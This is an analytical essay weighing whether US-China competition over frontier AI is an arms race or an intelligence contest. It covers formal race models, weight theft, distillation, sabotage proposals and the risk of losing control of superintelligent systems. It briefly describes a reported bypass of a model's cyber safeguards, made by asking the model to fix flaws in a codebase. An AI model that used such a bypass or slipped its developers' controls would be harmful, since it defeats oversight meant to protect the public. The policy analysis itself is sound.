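# Arms race or intelligence contest: two models of state competition over frontier AI

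## What is being competed for, and how to judge a model of it

States, mainly the United States and China, are competing to build, own and use frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Politicians usually call this competition an arms race. A rival model, from the study of espionage and cyber conflict, treats it as an intelligence contest, in which states steal, recruit, sabotage and conceal while staying below the threshold of war. The two models imply different dangers and policies, so it matters which describes the competition better, and for what purposes.

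### The technology

*Securing AI Model Weights*, from the American research organisation RAND, defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models at the time of its development, so a model that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary now.

These models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Each strength is a number called a weight. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. Over billions or trillions of examples, this process leaves the network with representations of the patterns in its data (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). *Beyond the Binary* (2026) sums up the finished weights as what the model has learned. They are in effect a very large file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the work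 that produced it.

That work is the training run, the long computation that produces the weights. Its first stage, pre-training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A later stage, post-training, refines the model for particular uses and takes less computing but a lot of human labour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of this pays for compute, the chips and computing capacity that developers need to train and run models.

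Distillation is a cheaper way to build a good model. A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Some researchers have improved a model considerably with as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. Distillation cannot push the frontier forward, since it needs a teacher that already exists, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that it can spread advanced capabilities even when the teacher's developer keeps the weights private.

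Know-how matters as well. A laboratory can keep its weights on a few secured servers, but not its ideas about how to train models, which sit in code, documents, messages and people's heads. A later RAND study notes that these ideas can leak through a conversation or a visible screen.

A state that wants to catch up can therefore pursue several things, using quite different methods. It can buy or make chips, which only one owner can use at a time, and hire people who know how to use them. Stealing weights, unlike taking a physical asset, leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Distillation may require only the access that a developer sells to any customer.

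### Who competes, and how far apart they are

Private American companies lead as of December 2026. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American champions at the frontier against a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download their weights. Open-weight releases usually leave out the training data and the software that produced the weights. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who took part in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), compares a closed model to a restaurant and an open one to a recipe, but without the data and software, an open-weight model is more like a finished dish. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot take back an open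 release.

How far Chinese developers trail depends a good deal on how the gap is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the best open-weight model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By the same method, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of capability, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. It also found that open-weight models of any nationality trailed closed ones by an average of four months in the first months of 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests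 with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that some models had been trained on the public questions or close variants of them.

Differences in score can look smaller still. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 percent between the top American and Chinese models in Stanford University's annual AI Index, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has described China as "trailing substantially". Each government has reasons to prefer its own version, but both descriptions have some support, because a model can be close to the frontier on general tests and far behind in a skill that matters to armies and spies. In July 2026 American and British government evaluators published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber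 Capabilities* (2026), on the predecessor of Moonshot's current model. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

Moonshot then narrowed the general gap further with Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched in October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored the model at 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. However, these comparisons exclude unreleased models, and Raschka allows that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A foreign intelligence service may be more interested in the unreleased models.

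Governments compete mostly by funding and regulating AI laboratories, restricting what a rival can buy, testing the rival's products and spying. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, thinks American limits on chip exports have slowed Chinese developers but have also given Beijing a strong reason to build its own chip industry. Private investment drives American AI, while state planning plays a larger part in China's. Chan doubts that the two countries have the same goal. American laboratories aim at artificial general intelligence, a system able to do nearly any mental task a person can, whereas Chinese policy puts more weight on getting existing AI into factories, hospitals and schools.

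### Two models and what they are for

In an arms race, rivals build up capabilities largely in response to each other. They do much of this openly, because each wants its rival to see it as the stronger side. James Lewis of CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, traces the idea's prominence to the late nineteenth century, when Britain built warships to keep its naval lead and its European competitors built their own to match or pass it.

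An intelligence contest is a mostly secret struggle to gain, protect and corrupt information and to weaken a rival without open force. It has no clear end, and a state does well in it by knowing more than its rival and hiding how much it knows. The American and Soviet spy services fought one throughout the Cold War. In *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest* (2019), the political scientist Joshua Rovner applied the term to conflict between states on computer networks, arguing that most of what states do there has little to do with the use of force.

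A model of international politics deliberately simplifies, using a few causes to explain behaviour so that an official or a scholar knows what to look for and what to expect next. It need not resemble its subject in every respect. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and found that the comparison was often useful despite the differences between the two technologies. It supplied a vocabulary for strategic problems and warnings about policies that had failed, and it made ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Lewis's point that AI is not a weapon is therefore a fair complaint about the name "arms race", but it does not settle whether states behave as they would in one.

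The choice of label still has consequences. US Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has said, "The U.S. cannot lose to China in the AI arms race." Ryan Hass of Brookings observes that the administration often uses the language of a race to explain its drive for more energy and less regulation. In an arms race, the dangers are falling behind, cutting corners to keep up, and a build-up that frightens both sides into war. The usual remedies are to build faster or to negotiate limits.

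Someone who sees an intelligence contest worries about theft, infiltration and hidden damage, and favors better security, counter-intelligence and unwritten rules. This view also changes what states can hope to achieve. The introduction to Chesney, Smeets and colleagues' *Policy Roundtable*, a debate among specialists on Rovner's idea, concludes that if cyber conflict is an intelligence contest, victory is not an achievable goal. It also suggests that states would have less need to negotiate new norms, because spies' long practice has already set the rules.

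Even within intelligence work, the right response depends on how an operation is classified. An article in War on the Rocks classes Russia's breach of American agencies through the software company SolarWinds as espionage, and Russian disinformation during American elections as covert action. It argues that more resilient networks may be the answer to the breach, and some kind of warning signal the answer to the meddling. Misjudging the kind of competition under way over AI could also lead to the wrong response. A government convinced that it is in an arms race might spend heavily on data centres whose most valuable contents a rival can copy, while one concerned only with espionage might secure its laboratories but let the rival outbuild it.

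### Three tests

A good model should fit what states do. It should also predict when conflict escalates, meaning that it grows in intensity or scope, up to war, and when states show restraint, meaning that they could harm a rival but choose not to.

Fit is hard to judge from the available evidence. As Lewis points out, anyone could count battleships or missiles, even if the count did not show how well a navy would use them. AI has no agreed unit of measurement, which is partly why estimates of China's lag range from three to ten months. Intelligence contests are even harder to measure. Rovner doubts that even an observer with access to everything two rival services had collected could name the winner, because a service may hold information that it does not understand or that its government ignores. The public record is also lopsided. Companies announce their data centres, but intelligence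 operations are secret, and those that become known are mostly ones that went wrong or that a victim chose to expose. A simple tally of known events would therefore favour the arms-race model, largely regardless of whether it is right.

In the arms-race model, the danger of escalation comes from the balance of capabilities, for instance when one side seems about to pull decisively ahead. In the intelligence-contest model, most covert operations do not provoke a violent response. Rovner argues in *The Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace* (2020) that victims of cyber operations are surprisingly tolerant of them, but that major attacks on critical infrastructure would risk a ferocious response.

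The same article makes a prediction of restraint that is useful because it could turn out to be wrong. Rovner writes that if rivals are coming to accept rules of the game, attackers should concentrate on some kinds of target and increasingly leave others alone. High-profile damaging attacks should become rare, and states should avoid malware that they cannot control.

A model that can explain every possible outcome makes no predictions. If sabotage halts a large American training run and the United States does nothing, a supporter of the intelligence-contest model can say that victims tolerate covert operations. If the United States retaliates hard, the same supporter can say that the data centre was critical infrastructure and therefore an exception. Unless supporters specify beforehand whether data centres count as critical infrastructure, neither response is evidence for or against the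 model. Supporters of the arms-race model can likewise say that China is racing if it matches American spending, and that it has become discouraged or is racing in secret if it does not.

Each model can also be true of a different part of the competition. In Chesney and colleagues' roundtable, Rovner grants that any international rivalry is likely to mix intelligence contests with military conflict and diplomacy. The competition over the atomic bomb is a precedent. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first bombs. Their spying helps explain how Moscow got its bomb so soon, but not why the United States and the Soviet Union went on building up their arsenals for decades. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's conclusion that even security as tight as the Manhattan Project's would let key ideas about AI leak to rivals.

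Spending on chips may follow one pattern and the theft of weights another, so calling one model better means little without stating its purpose. A finance ministry deciding how much compute to buy and a security officer deciding who may enter the server room could reasonably choose different models.

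## The case for calling it an arms race

Two states can end up in an arms race even if neither is aggressive and both would rather avoid one. This can happen when neither can be sure of the other's intentions and no higher authority can enforce their promises.

### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of this problem. A security dilemma exists when the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states often have no purely defensive measure like that. Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy able to do that could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before 1914, the British saw an offensive weapon aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were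 partly right but overlooked that German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the British fleet, as the Germans knew well.

The dilemma is worse when a state can't tell its rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones, and when attack is easier than defence. When defence is easier, if a rival spends a dollar on offensive forces, a state can restore its safety for less than a dollar. If the rival responds, its increase will be smaller still, and the build-up settles down. When attack is easier, each side has reason to build offensive forces and to react quickly and strongly, because waiting for clear evidence of the other's plans could be fatal.

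How much a state would suffer if a rival got ahead also matters. Jervis recalls the American argument over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters thought it would almost certainly be catastrophic if the Soviets got the bomb first. People often disagree about racing to build advanced AI for much the same reason.

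### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, put the idea of action and reaction into mathematics. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives his two equations as:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are two countries' levels of arms and t is time, so dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The constant k measures how strongly the first country reacts to the second's arms, and l measures how strongly the second reacts to the first's. Richardson called a and b "fatigue", because the more arms a country already has, the more their burden slows further growth. The constants g and h are "grievances", which lead each country to arm even if its rival has no arms.

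Suppose a = b = 1, g = h = 10, and both countries start with no arms. If k = l = 0.5, each first adds arms at 10 units a year. When both have 10 units, the rate has fallen to 0.5 × 10 − 10 + 10 = 5. At 20 units it is 10 − 20 + 10 = 0, so both countries stop there. If they start with more than 20 each, they come down to the same level.

If k and l rise to 1.2 and nothing else changes, the rate at 20 units each is 24 − 20 + 10 = 14, faster than at the start, and at 100 units it is 30. The two countries would not stop at any positive level. After 20 years each has nearly 2,700 units and is adding more every year. Settling their quarrels at that stage would not help much, because the arms already in place would keep the growth going even if g and h were zero.

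With positive grievances, the build-up settles if kl is less than ab and grows without limit otherwise. Because the condition depends on the product kl, one calm country can stabilise a pair. If k = 1.2 but l = 0.5, the product is 0.6 and the levels settle at 55 for the nervous country and 37.5 for the calm one, both higher than in the first example. If l rises to about 0.83, the build-up no longer settles.

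Richardson tested the equations on the two European alliances, whose military spending grew exponentially from 1908 to 1914, and Jervis agrees that the theory suits those years. Later evidence is thinner. Smith reports that India and Pakistan seemed to follow a stable pattern of this kind from 1962 to 1997, but that it apparently broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Results also depend on how researchers measure arms and which form of equation they use.

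Exponential growth on both sides also does not show a race, especially in AI, because pressures inside each country can produce it without any reaction to the other. American and Chinese companies build data centres because they expect customers, and they might spend just as much if the other country had no AI industry. Richardson said his equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think", so they are more useful as a warning than as a forecast.

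### Trading safety for speed

In Richardson's model, countries can get ahead only by adding arms, but an AI developer can also do so by taking less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice, with n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow the team down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

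How much a team will risk depends on its enmity, e, towards the other teams. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e = 0, it does not mind who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others do. Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, even their own. If a team lowers its safety level, s, by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, s is 1 and there is no risk of disaster.

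The chance of disaster rises as teams learn more about capabilities. If each team learns its own capability, a team that finds itself weak will gamble, and the overall chance of disaster rises to one in three. If every team knows every capability, it rises to five in twelve. The leader can then see exactly how close its nearest rival is and takes only as much care as its lead allows, setting its safety level at the lead divided by e. With e = 1, a lead of 0.3 means a 70 percent chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more lets the winner take every precaution.

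The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for a few other cases:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger, and in these examples having more than two teams greatly increases it. The last row shows that more knowledge does not always mean more danger. When skill counts for little compared with risk-taking and the teams are not bitter enemies, it is safer for them to know about each other than to know only about themselves, though it is safest if they know about neither.

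The model is highly simplified, with a single winner, a single finish, and no way for one team to steal from another. It still suggests a reason to worry about accurate intelligence, since a government that learns its rival is only weeks behind may decide to cut testing short. Secrecy is not an easy solution, though, because it can hinder the trust that teams need to reach agreements, as Armstrong and colleagues note. Hatz describes a later model, by Stafford and colleagues, in which the danger is also particularly high between closely matched competitors. In this later model, investment in safety can even raise the risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

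### What the United States has done

The *2024 Report to Congress*, the annual report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, made the plainest American call for a race. Its top recommendation, according to the government technology news outlet MeriTalk, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. Commissioner Jacob Helberg gave the reason in a report carried by the broker XM: "China is racing towards AGI." Each side in a security dilemma reasons this way about the other. The commission can only advise, however, and its members have a reputation for hawkish proposals.

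The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 has more weight because it is government policy. It opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Asia Times quotes another passage, in which the administration expects whoever has the largest AI ecosystem to gain military as well as economic benefits. The infrastructure section comes closest to Richardson's model. There the administration complains that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid, and proposes to build more capacity.

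Other parts of the plan fit ordinary industrial policy better than an arms race. The administration wants to cut regulation, train workers and sell American AI to allies. It also wants to win market share by encouraging open-weight models, which Chinese developers can download too, whereas governments in a nuclear arms race tried to keep their bomb designs from rivals.

Limiting chip exports is a way to race by holding the rival back. In Richardson's terms, the limits raise b, the burden on China of each further step. They may also raise l, by pushing Beijing to make its own chips. This looks like action and reaction, but Washington has repeatedly loosened the limits, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take this as a sign that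 the American government has not consistently behaved as if it were racing.

In June 2026 the United States applied export controls to an American developer's models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company concluded it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone. Anthropic's less powerful models stayed available.

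The two models have the same underlying abilities, but Fable has safeguards meant to keep ordinary users from using the strongest cyber skills. Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a way around those safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic said that other public models could do the same work and that defenders used them for it every day.

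The government soon relented, first letting more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos. On 30 June Anthropic announced that officials had relaxed the controls, and by the next day Fable was available again worldwide. In return, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to work with other companies on a common scale for how serious such bypasses are, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

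This episode shows that Washington regards the most capable models as a matter of national security, but it is poor evidence that Washington was reacting to a rival. The government did treat commercial software as a strategic good and bar foreigners from using it. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quotes, thought Anthropic had invited this by describing its product as a munition: "eventually a government takes you at your word." But the reported trigger was a flaw in an American product, not anything China had built. The directive also shut out the British along with the Chinese, and Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not understand why an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would do that. Some observers saw the directive as punishment, since Anthropic had already fallen out with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

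### The fear of a decisive advantage

To explain what could make such fears strong enough to sustain a race, Rendall and colleagues start from the possibility that AI systems will speed up AI research, with each generation helping to build a better one. A country with a small lead might then pull away very quickly. Some analysts fear that it could use its more advanced AI to find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to build a missile defence that nothing gets through. The enemy's nuclear deterrent would then no longer protect it, and the leading country would have a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on other states.

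The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because countermeasures could defeat such methods and even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Even if either view is right, governments might still react badly, because a state that believes it is about to lose its deterrent has the same reason to hurry whether or not it is correct. AI makes this mistake easier to make, since AI capability is hard to measure and cyberattacks may have weakened a state's forces without its knowledge.

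Rendall and colleagues oppose racing, and their paper mainly describes its dangers. The country that starts a race may lose it. A race may also bring war, by automating weapons, confusing each side about the balance of power and raising fears that the balance is about to shift. The third danger, which has no parallel in earlier arms races, is that people could lose control of a system much more intelligent than they are. Safe systems take longer to build than unsafe ones, so two governments that each fear coming second have a reason to cut the time spent making theirs controllable. *Racing to the Precipice* describes the same tradeoff between speed and safety for teams rather than states.

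Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent advocate of racing, draws the opposite lesson from the same reasoning. He argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely, partly because a healthy lead would give it time to work on safety. The model supports him when everyone's capabilities are known, because a leader far enough ahead can then take the time to be careful. Rendall and colleagues reply that he takes too much for granted. China would have to let the United States pull ahead without launching a preventive war, and Washington would then have to use its lead for safety, in which they think the Trump administration has shown little interest. They recommend sharing methods for keeping AI under control, even with rivals, as the United States once told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

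As of October 2026, Rendall and colleagues do not think China appears bent on racing to superintelligence, which is a problem for anyone who thinks the race has already begun. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and in public, at least, the Chinese government does not talk or act as if it were trying to get there first. Much of the talk of a race comes from Americans, including technology companies that stand to gain from it. Helberg took the opposite view of China in 2024. A secret Chinese programme would not show up in public statements, but the burden of proof lies with whoever says there is one.

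If they are right, the situation resembles the Richardson example with one nervous country and one calm one. The United States builds partly because it fears what China is doing, while China builds mostly for its own reasons. This is not a full arms race, and it need not become one while l stays low. Rendall and colleagues worry that l will rise, because Chinese leaders who keep hearing that America is racing for dominance may decide they have to race too.

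### A technology that is not a weapon

The usual objection to the term "arms race" is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and not a weapon. Hatz found that this is why scholars tend to reject the term for AI competition as a whole. James Lewis of CEPA adds that dozens of private companies are competing for profit, and that revenue and market share are the best measures of who is ahead. This seems correct for most of the AI industry.

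This does not rule out the arms race model. Many of the scholars in Hatz's review accept that a wider technology race could contain an arms race in military uses of AI. States have also treated civilian technology as a threat before. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author reasoned that Britain would gain a defensive advantage if only it built a line, and Russia an offensive one if only it did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out at great expense. He recommended building, and did not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

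Like a railway, a frontier model has both civilian and military uses, and it is at least as hard to classify. Anthropic says the request that alarmed American officials in June was to repair software. A model that finds flaws for a defender also finds them for an attacker, and nobody outside a country can tell which use a training run there will serve. Jervis argues that a security dilemma is more severe when states cannot tell defence from offence. AI's general usefulness may therefore make "arms race" a less accurate name for the competition while strengthening the security dilemma behind it.

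The objection still partly holds for spending on AI, most of which would probably go ahead without any foreign rival. Supporters of the model therefore need to explain what would not happen without one: government programmes, export controls, military adoption and any decisions by officials to drop safety measures for fear of falling behind. These account for a small share of total spending, but governments control them most directly.

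### Three predictions

The model's most basic prediction is that each state builds up in response to the other. If Washington paid for a very large government training run, Beijing should respond within a year or two by raising state spending on compute beyond anything its companies had planned for their customers, and Washington should respond in the same way to a Chinese build-up. Even very high spending by both governments is not an arms race if each follows its own budget and markets regardless of what the other does.

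If the competition is an arms race, threats, emergency sanctions and military alerts should also cluster around moments when one country seems about to take a lead in capability that the other could never close. This prediction would be wrong if both governments saw such a lead open and the one behind carried on as before. It would also be wrong if the worst crises came from exposed thefts or sabotage while the two sides were level.

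Finally, the arms race model predicts that neither government will hold back on its own while its rival is close behind. Each would loosen rules that slow its leading developers as the gap narrows, and neither would sell the other the means of catching up without getting a verifiable limit in return. The H200 sales already count against this prediction. The June directive, which took two leading American AI models out of use for over two weeks, is weaker evidence against it. Supporters of the arms race model would find it much harder to explain a lasting American delay on new AI models that continued after a Chinese developer had caught up.

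## The case for calling it an intelligence contest

The arms-race model leaves out theft and deception, which Joshua Rovner made central to his 2019 account of cyber conflict. He had just spent a year as a resident scholar at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, and Cyber Command, which runs the American military's operations on computer networks.

### Rovner's five elements

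Rovner lists five elements of an intelligence contest. First, rivals compete to collect more and better information. Second, they compete to exploit it, for instance by copying a weapon from stolen plans. Third, each works covertly to weaken the other's morale, institutions and alliances. Fourth, each tries to disable the other's capabilities through sabotage. The fifth element is prepositioning, which means placing spies or hidden software where they can collect intelligence if a conflict comes.

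He contrasts this with a military contest, which is a test of physical power. Much of a military contest takes place in the open, because exercises and troop movements deter enemies and reassure allies only if others can see them. If it is still unclear which side is stronger, the two can settle the question by fighting, which they cannot do in an intelligence contest.

Rovner acknowledges that arms races and intelligence contests overlap. Sabotaging a rival's weapons shifts the balance of power, just as building more weapons does. Armies also keep some new weapons secret when they expect to fight, so a secret government AI laboratory would not by itself be a sign of an intelligence contest.

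### Deterrence, winning and war

Rovner calls deterrence "mostly irrelevant" in an intelligence contest. Hardly anyone believes a state would use violence to stop spying, and Rovner thinks this is probably why small states have spied on large ones for centuries. Threats also do little against covert action if the victim can't tell who was responsible. Better defences don't put attackers off for long either, since most intrusions are cheap and a state that fails can try again. Rovner makes an exception for critical infrastructure because major attacks on it take a lot of time, money and organisation and endanger civilians, which makes a threat to retaliate believable.

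If he is right, and the same holds for AI, Washington cannot threaten Beijing into leaving American laboratories alone, but it can help make theft harder. A company can keep its model weights in far fewer places than a government keeps its email, so good security might stop many thefts even if it deterred nobody from trying.

Rovner's claim that nobody can readily tell who is winning fits cyber conflict better than it fits AI. A stolen design may be useless to an intelligence service that cannot reverse engineer it, and a rise in reported break-ins may only reflect the growth of the internet. Public tests, by contrast, let observers compare AI models. Futurism, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025.

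Test scores don't show how a developer caught up. American private investors spent $258.9 billion on AI in 2025 and Chinese ones $12.4 billion, yet the best models from the two countries stayed within a few percent of each other. Copying might explain part of this, as might Chinese state funding, which these figures leave out, published research, or cheaper training methods. Observers can therefore tell roughly which country has the better models, but not which is winning the intelligence contest.

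Rovner also suggests that covert action can substitute for war. States may quietly tolerate each other's operations because war would be worse, and a leader who feels pressure to act in a crisis can order a cyber operation instead of an air strike. A government alarmed by a rival's training run might corrupt the run instead of destroying the data centre. But in a 2020 essay, Rovner warned that aggressive espionage and sabotage could also prolong hostility by delaying better relations that both sides had reason to want.

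An intelligence contest that avoids war could still make AI more dangerous. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an online post about what the history of atomic spying implies for AI, argues that spies tend to shrink the leader's lead and make competitors more hostile. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when enmity is at its maximum and every team knows every capability, a theft that cut the lead from 1 to 0.4 would raise the chance of disaster from zero to 60 percent. Enmity does not change in this example, so the smaller lead alone produces the extra danger. One reader of the post doubted that spying creates much hostility, since even allies do it all the time, but the danger in this example would rise even if that is true.

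### Applying the elements to frontier AI

Rovner wrote about computer networks, and no author seems to have applied his model to frontier AI by name. Any match between the model's five elements and the competition over AI is therefore a reconstruction that neither he nor his critics have endorsed.

Some writers come close to calling the competition an intelligence contest. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, argues that artificial general intelligence would be an information technology and would have military effects only when someone connected it to hardware or infrastructure. A Lawfare article says the competition between the United States and China has no finish line because each side can copy digital technology so easily. In the role-playing exercises behind *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), stealing model weights or algorithmic secrets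 was among the most common moves, and the victims often found out only near the end. Players risk nothing by stealing in a game, so this is better evidence that theft is tempting than that governments will do it.

Collecting information is the element of an intelligence contest that best fits the competition over AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, orders the director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI technologies, along with foreign uses of AI and AI policies that threaten American security or competitiveness. But much of this information is not secret. For example, an American analyst can download Kimi K3.1 Pro to find out what it can do. Spies are more useful for finding out about unreleased models, training methods and a government's plans.

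Distillation campaigns against a rival's models are an example of exploiting information. The memorandum directs security agencies to help willing companies guard against these campaigns, and also provides for help with vetting staff and protecting data centres. Stolen weights would be easier to exploit than most stolen secrets because they need no reverse engineering.

The intelligence contest model fits less well when companies, rather than states, do the exploiting. Rovner's contest is between states, but *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that in the United States, companies currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to build powerful AI. A Chinese company that distils an American model to sell a cheaper product may be acting for its own profit, even if the Chinese state benefits. Hatz's point that AI is a general-purpose technology is therefore a problem for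 both models, since most of what AI companies do is neither arming nor spying.

Undermining morale, institutions and alliances is the weakest match. A foreign service could plausibly set up fake local groups to oppose American data centres, or spread rumours among America's allies that American models spied on their users. Such a campaign would be an ordinary influence operation that happened to be about AI. Dumbacher worries that AI-generated forgeries could mislead intelligence analysts or a president's staff, but in that case AI is a tool of the contest and not what the rivals are competing for.

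Rovner mostly has small-scale sabotage in mind. He describes it as a way to add to the everyday hitches that slow every bureaucracy, so that the victims lose time and money and start to blame each other. A training run that kept crashing for no clear reason would fit this well. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the more obvious example of sabotage, but it fits less well. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes MAIM as a proposed regime in which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. Because this is a form of deterrence, it works only if each government knows that the other can and will wreck its project, whereas Rovner's saboteurs usually prefer to leave their victims guessing.

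Prepositioning might mean recruiting an engineer or hiding software in a data centre's network, then waiting for a crisis to use either one. The memorandum addresses a related fear by requiring agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that American forces depend on. However, Rovner's element concerns access for collecting intelligence, while the memorandum concerns control of the system itself and is aimed at American suppliers as much as at foreign spies.

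In the same orders, officials promise "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries and ask for a plan to build secure computing facilities. Supporters of the arms-race model could quote those passages just as fairly. The officials evidently saw no need to choose between building faster than a rival and spying on it.

### The dispute over the original model

Specialists disagree about whether the intelligence contest model fits even cyber conflict. In the main debate, Chesney, Smeets and colleagues' *Cyber Conflict as an Intelligence Contest* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2020), six authors split almost evenly.

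Jon Lindsay, then at the University of Toronto, defended the model by explaining how deception works. Defence resists an attack and deterrence warns against one, whereas deception leads the target to act against its own interests, willingly and without realising it. Deception depends on some existing cooperation that the deceiver can abuse, such as trust among a mole's colleagues or, in the case of malware, users' willingness to install software. Lindsay therefore defines intelligence as "secret statecraft" and regards cyber conflict as its digital form.

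His account fits AI well, perhaps better than Rovner's list does. Someone who distils a model while posing as an ordinary customer depends on the developer's willingness to sell to strangers. The developer could stop this by selling only to people it had vetted, but would then lose much of its market.

Michael Warner, Cyber Command's historian, objected that real intelligence work is small in scale. Every person who knows a secret makes exposure more likely, so spies have always had to limit their operations. The internet removed much of that limit. Russia's Internet Research Agency could directly engage millions of Americans during the 2016 election, far more than earlier covert campaigns could. Warner also thought the serious cyber conflicts were ideological, between liberal states and governments that feared liberal ideas, and looked more like a cold war than a contest between spy services.

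Michael Fischerkeller of the Institute for Defense Analyses and Richard Harknett of the University of Cincinnati made the most damaging objection. Because networks constantly connect all states, they argued, a state that waits to be attacked will lose ground. It does better to keep taking small gains that the victim does not notice, or cannot or will not reverse. No single gain matters much, but a long campaign of them can shift power between states without threats or war. Their best example is North Korea, which a United Nations panel estimated in 2019 had raised $2 billion for its weapons programmes by stealing from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. Fischerkeller and Harknett thought these thefts were too consequential to count as mere intelligence work, and treated the intelligence contest as one part of a larger strategic competition.

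Lindsay had also argued elsewhere that deception is hard to scale, because it is less likely to succeed against more valuable targets and each well-defended target needs its own deception. Fischerkeller and Harknett replied that a state can avoid this problem by going after many weakly defended targets, as Chinese hackers did when they stole from hundreds of American companies.

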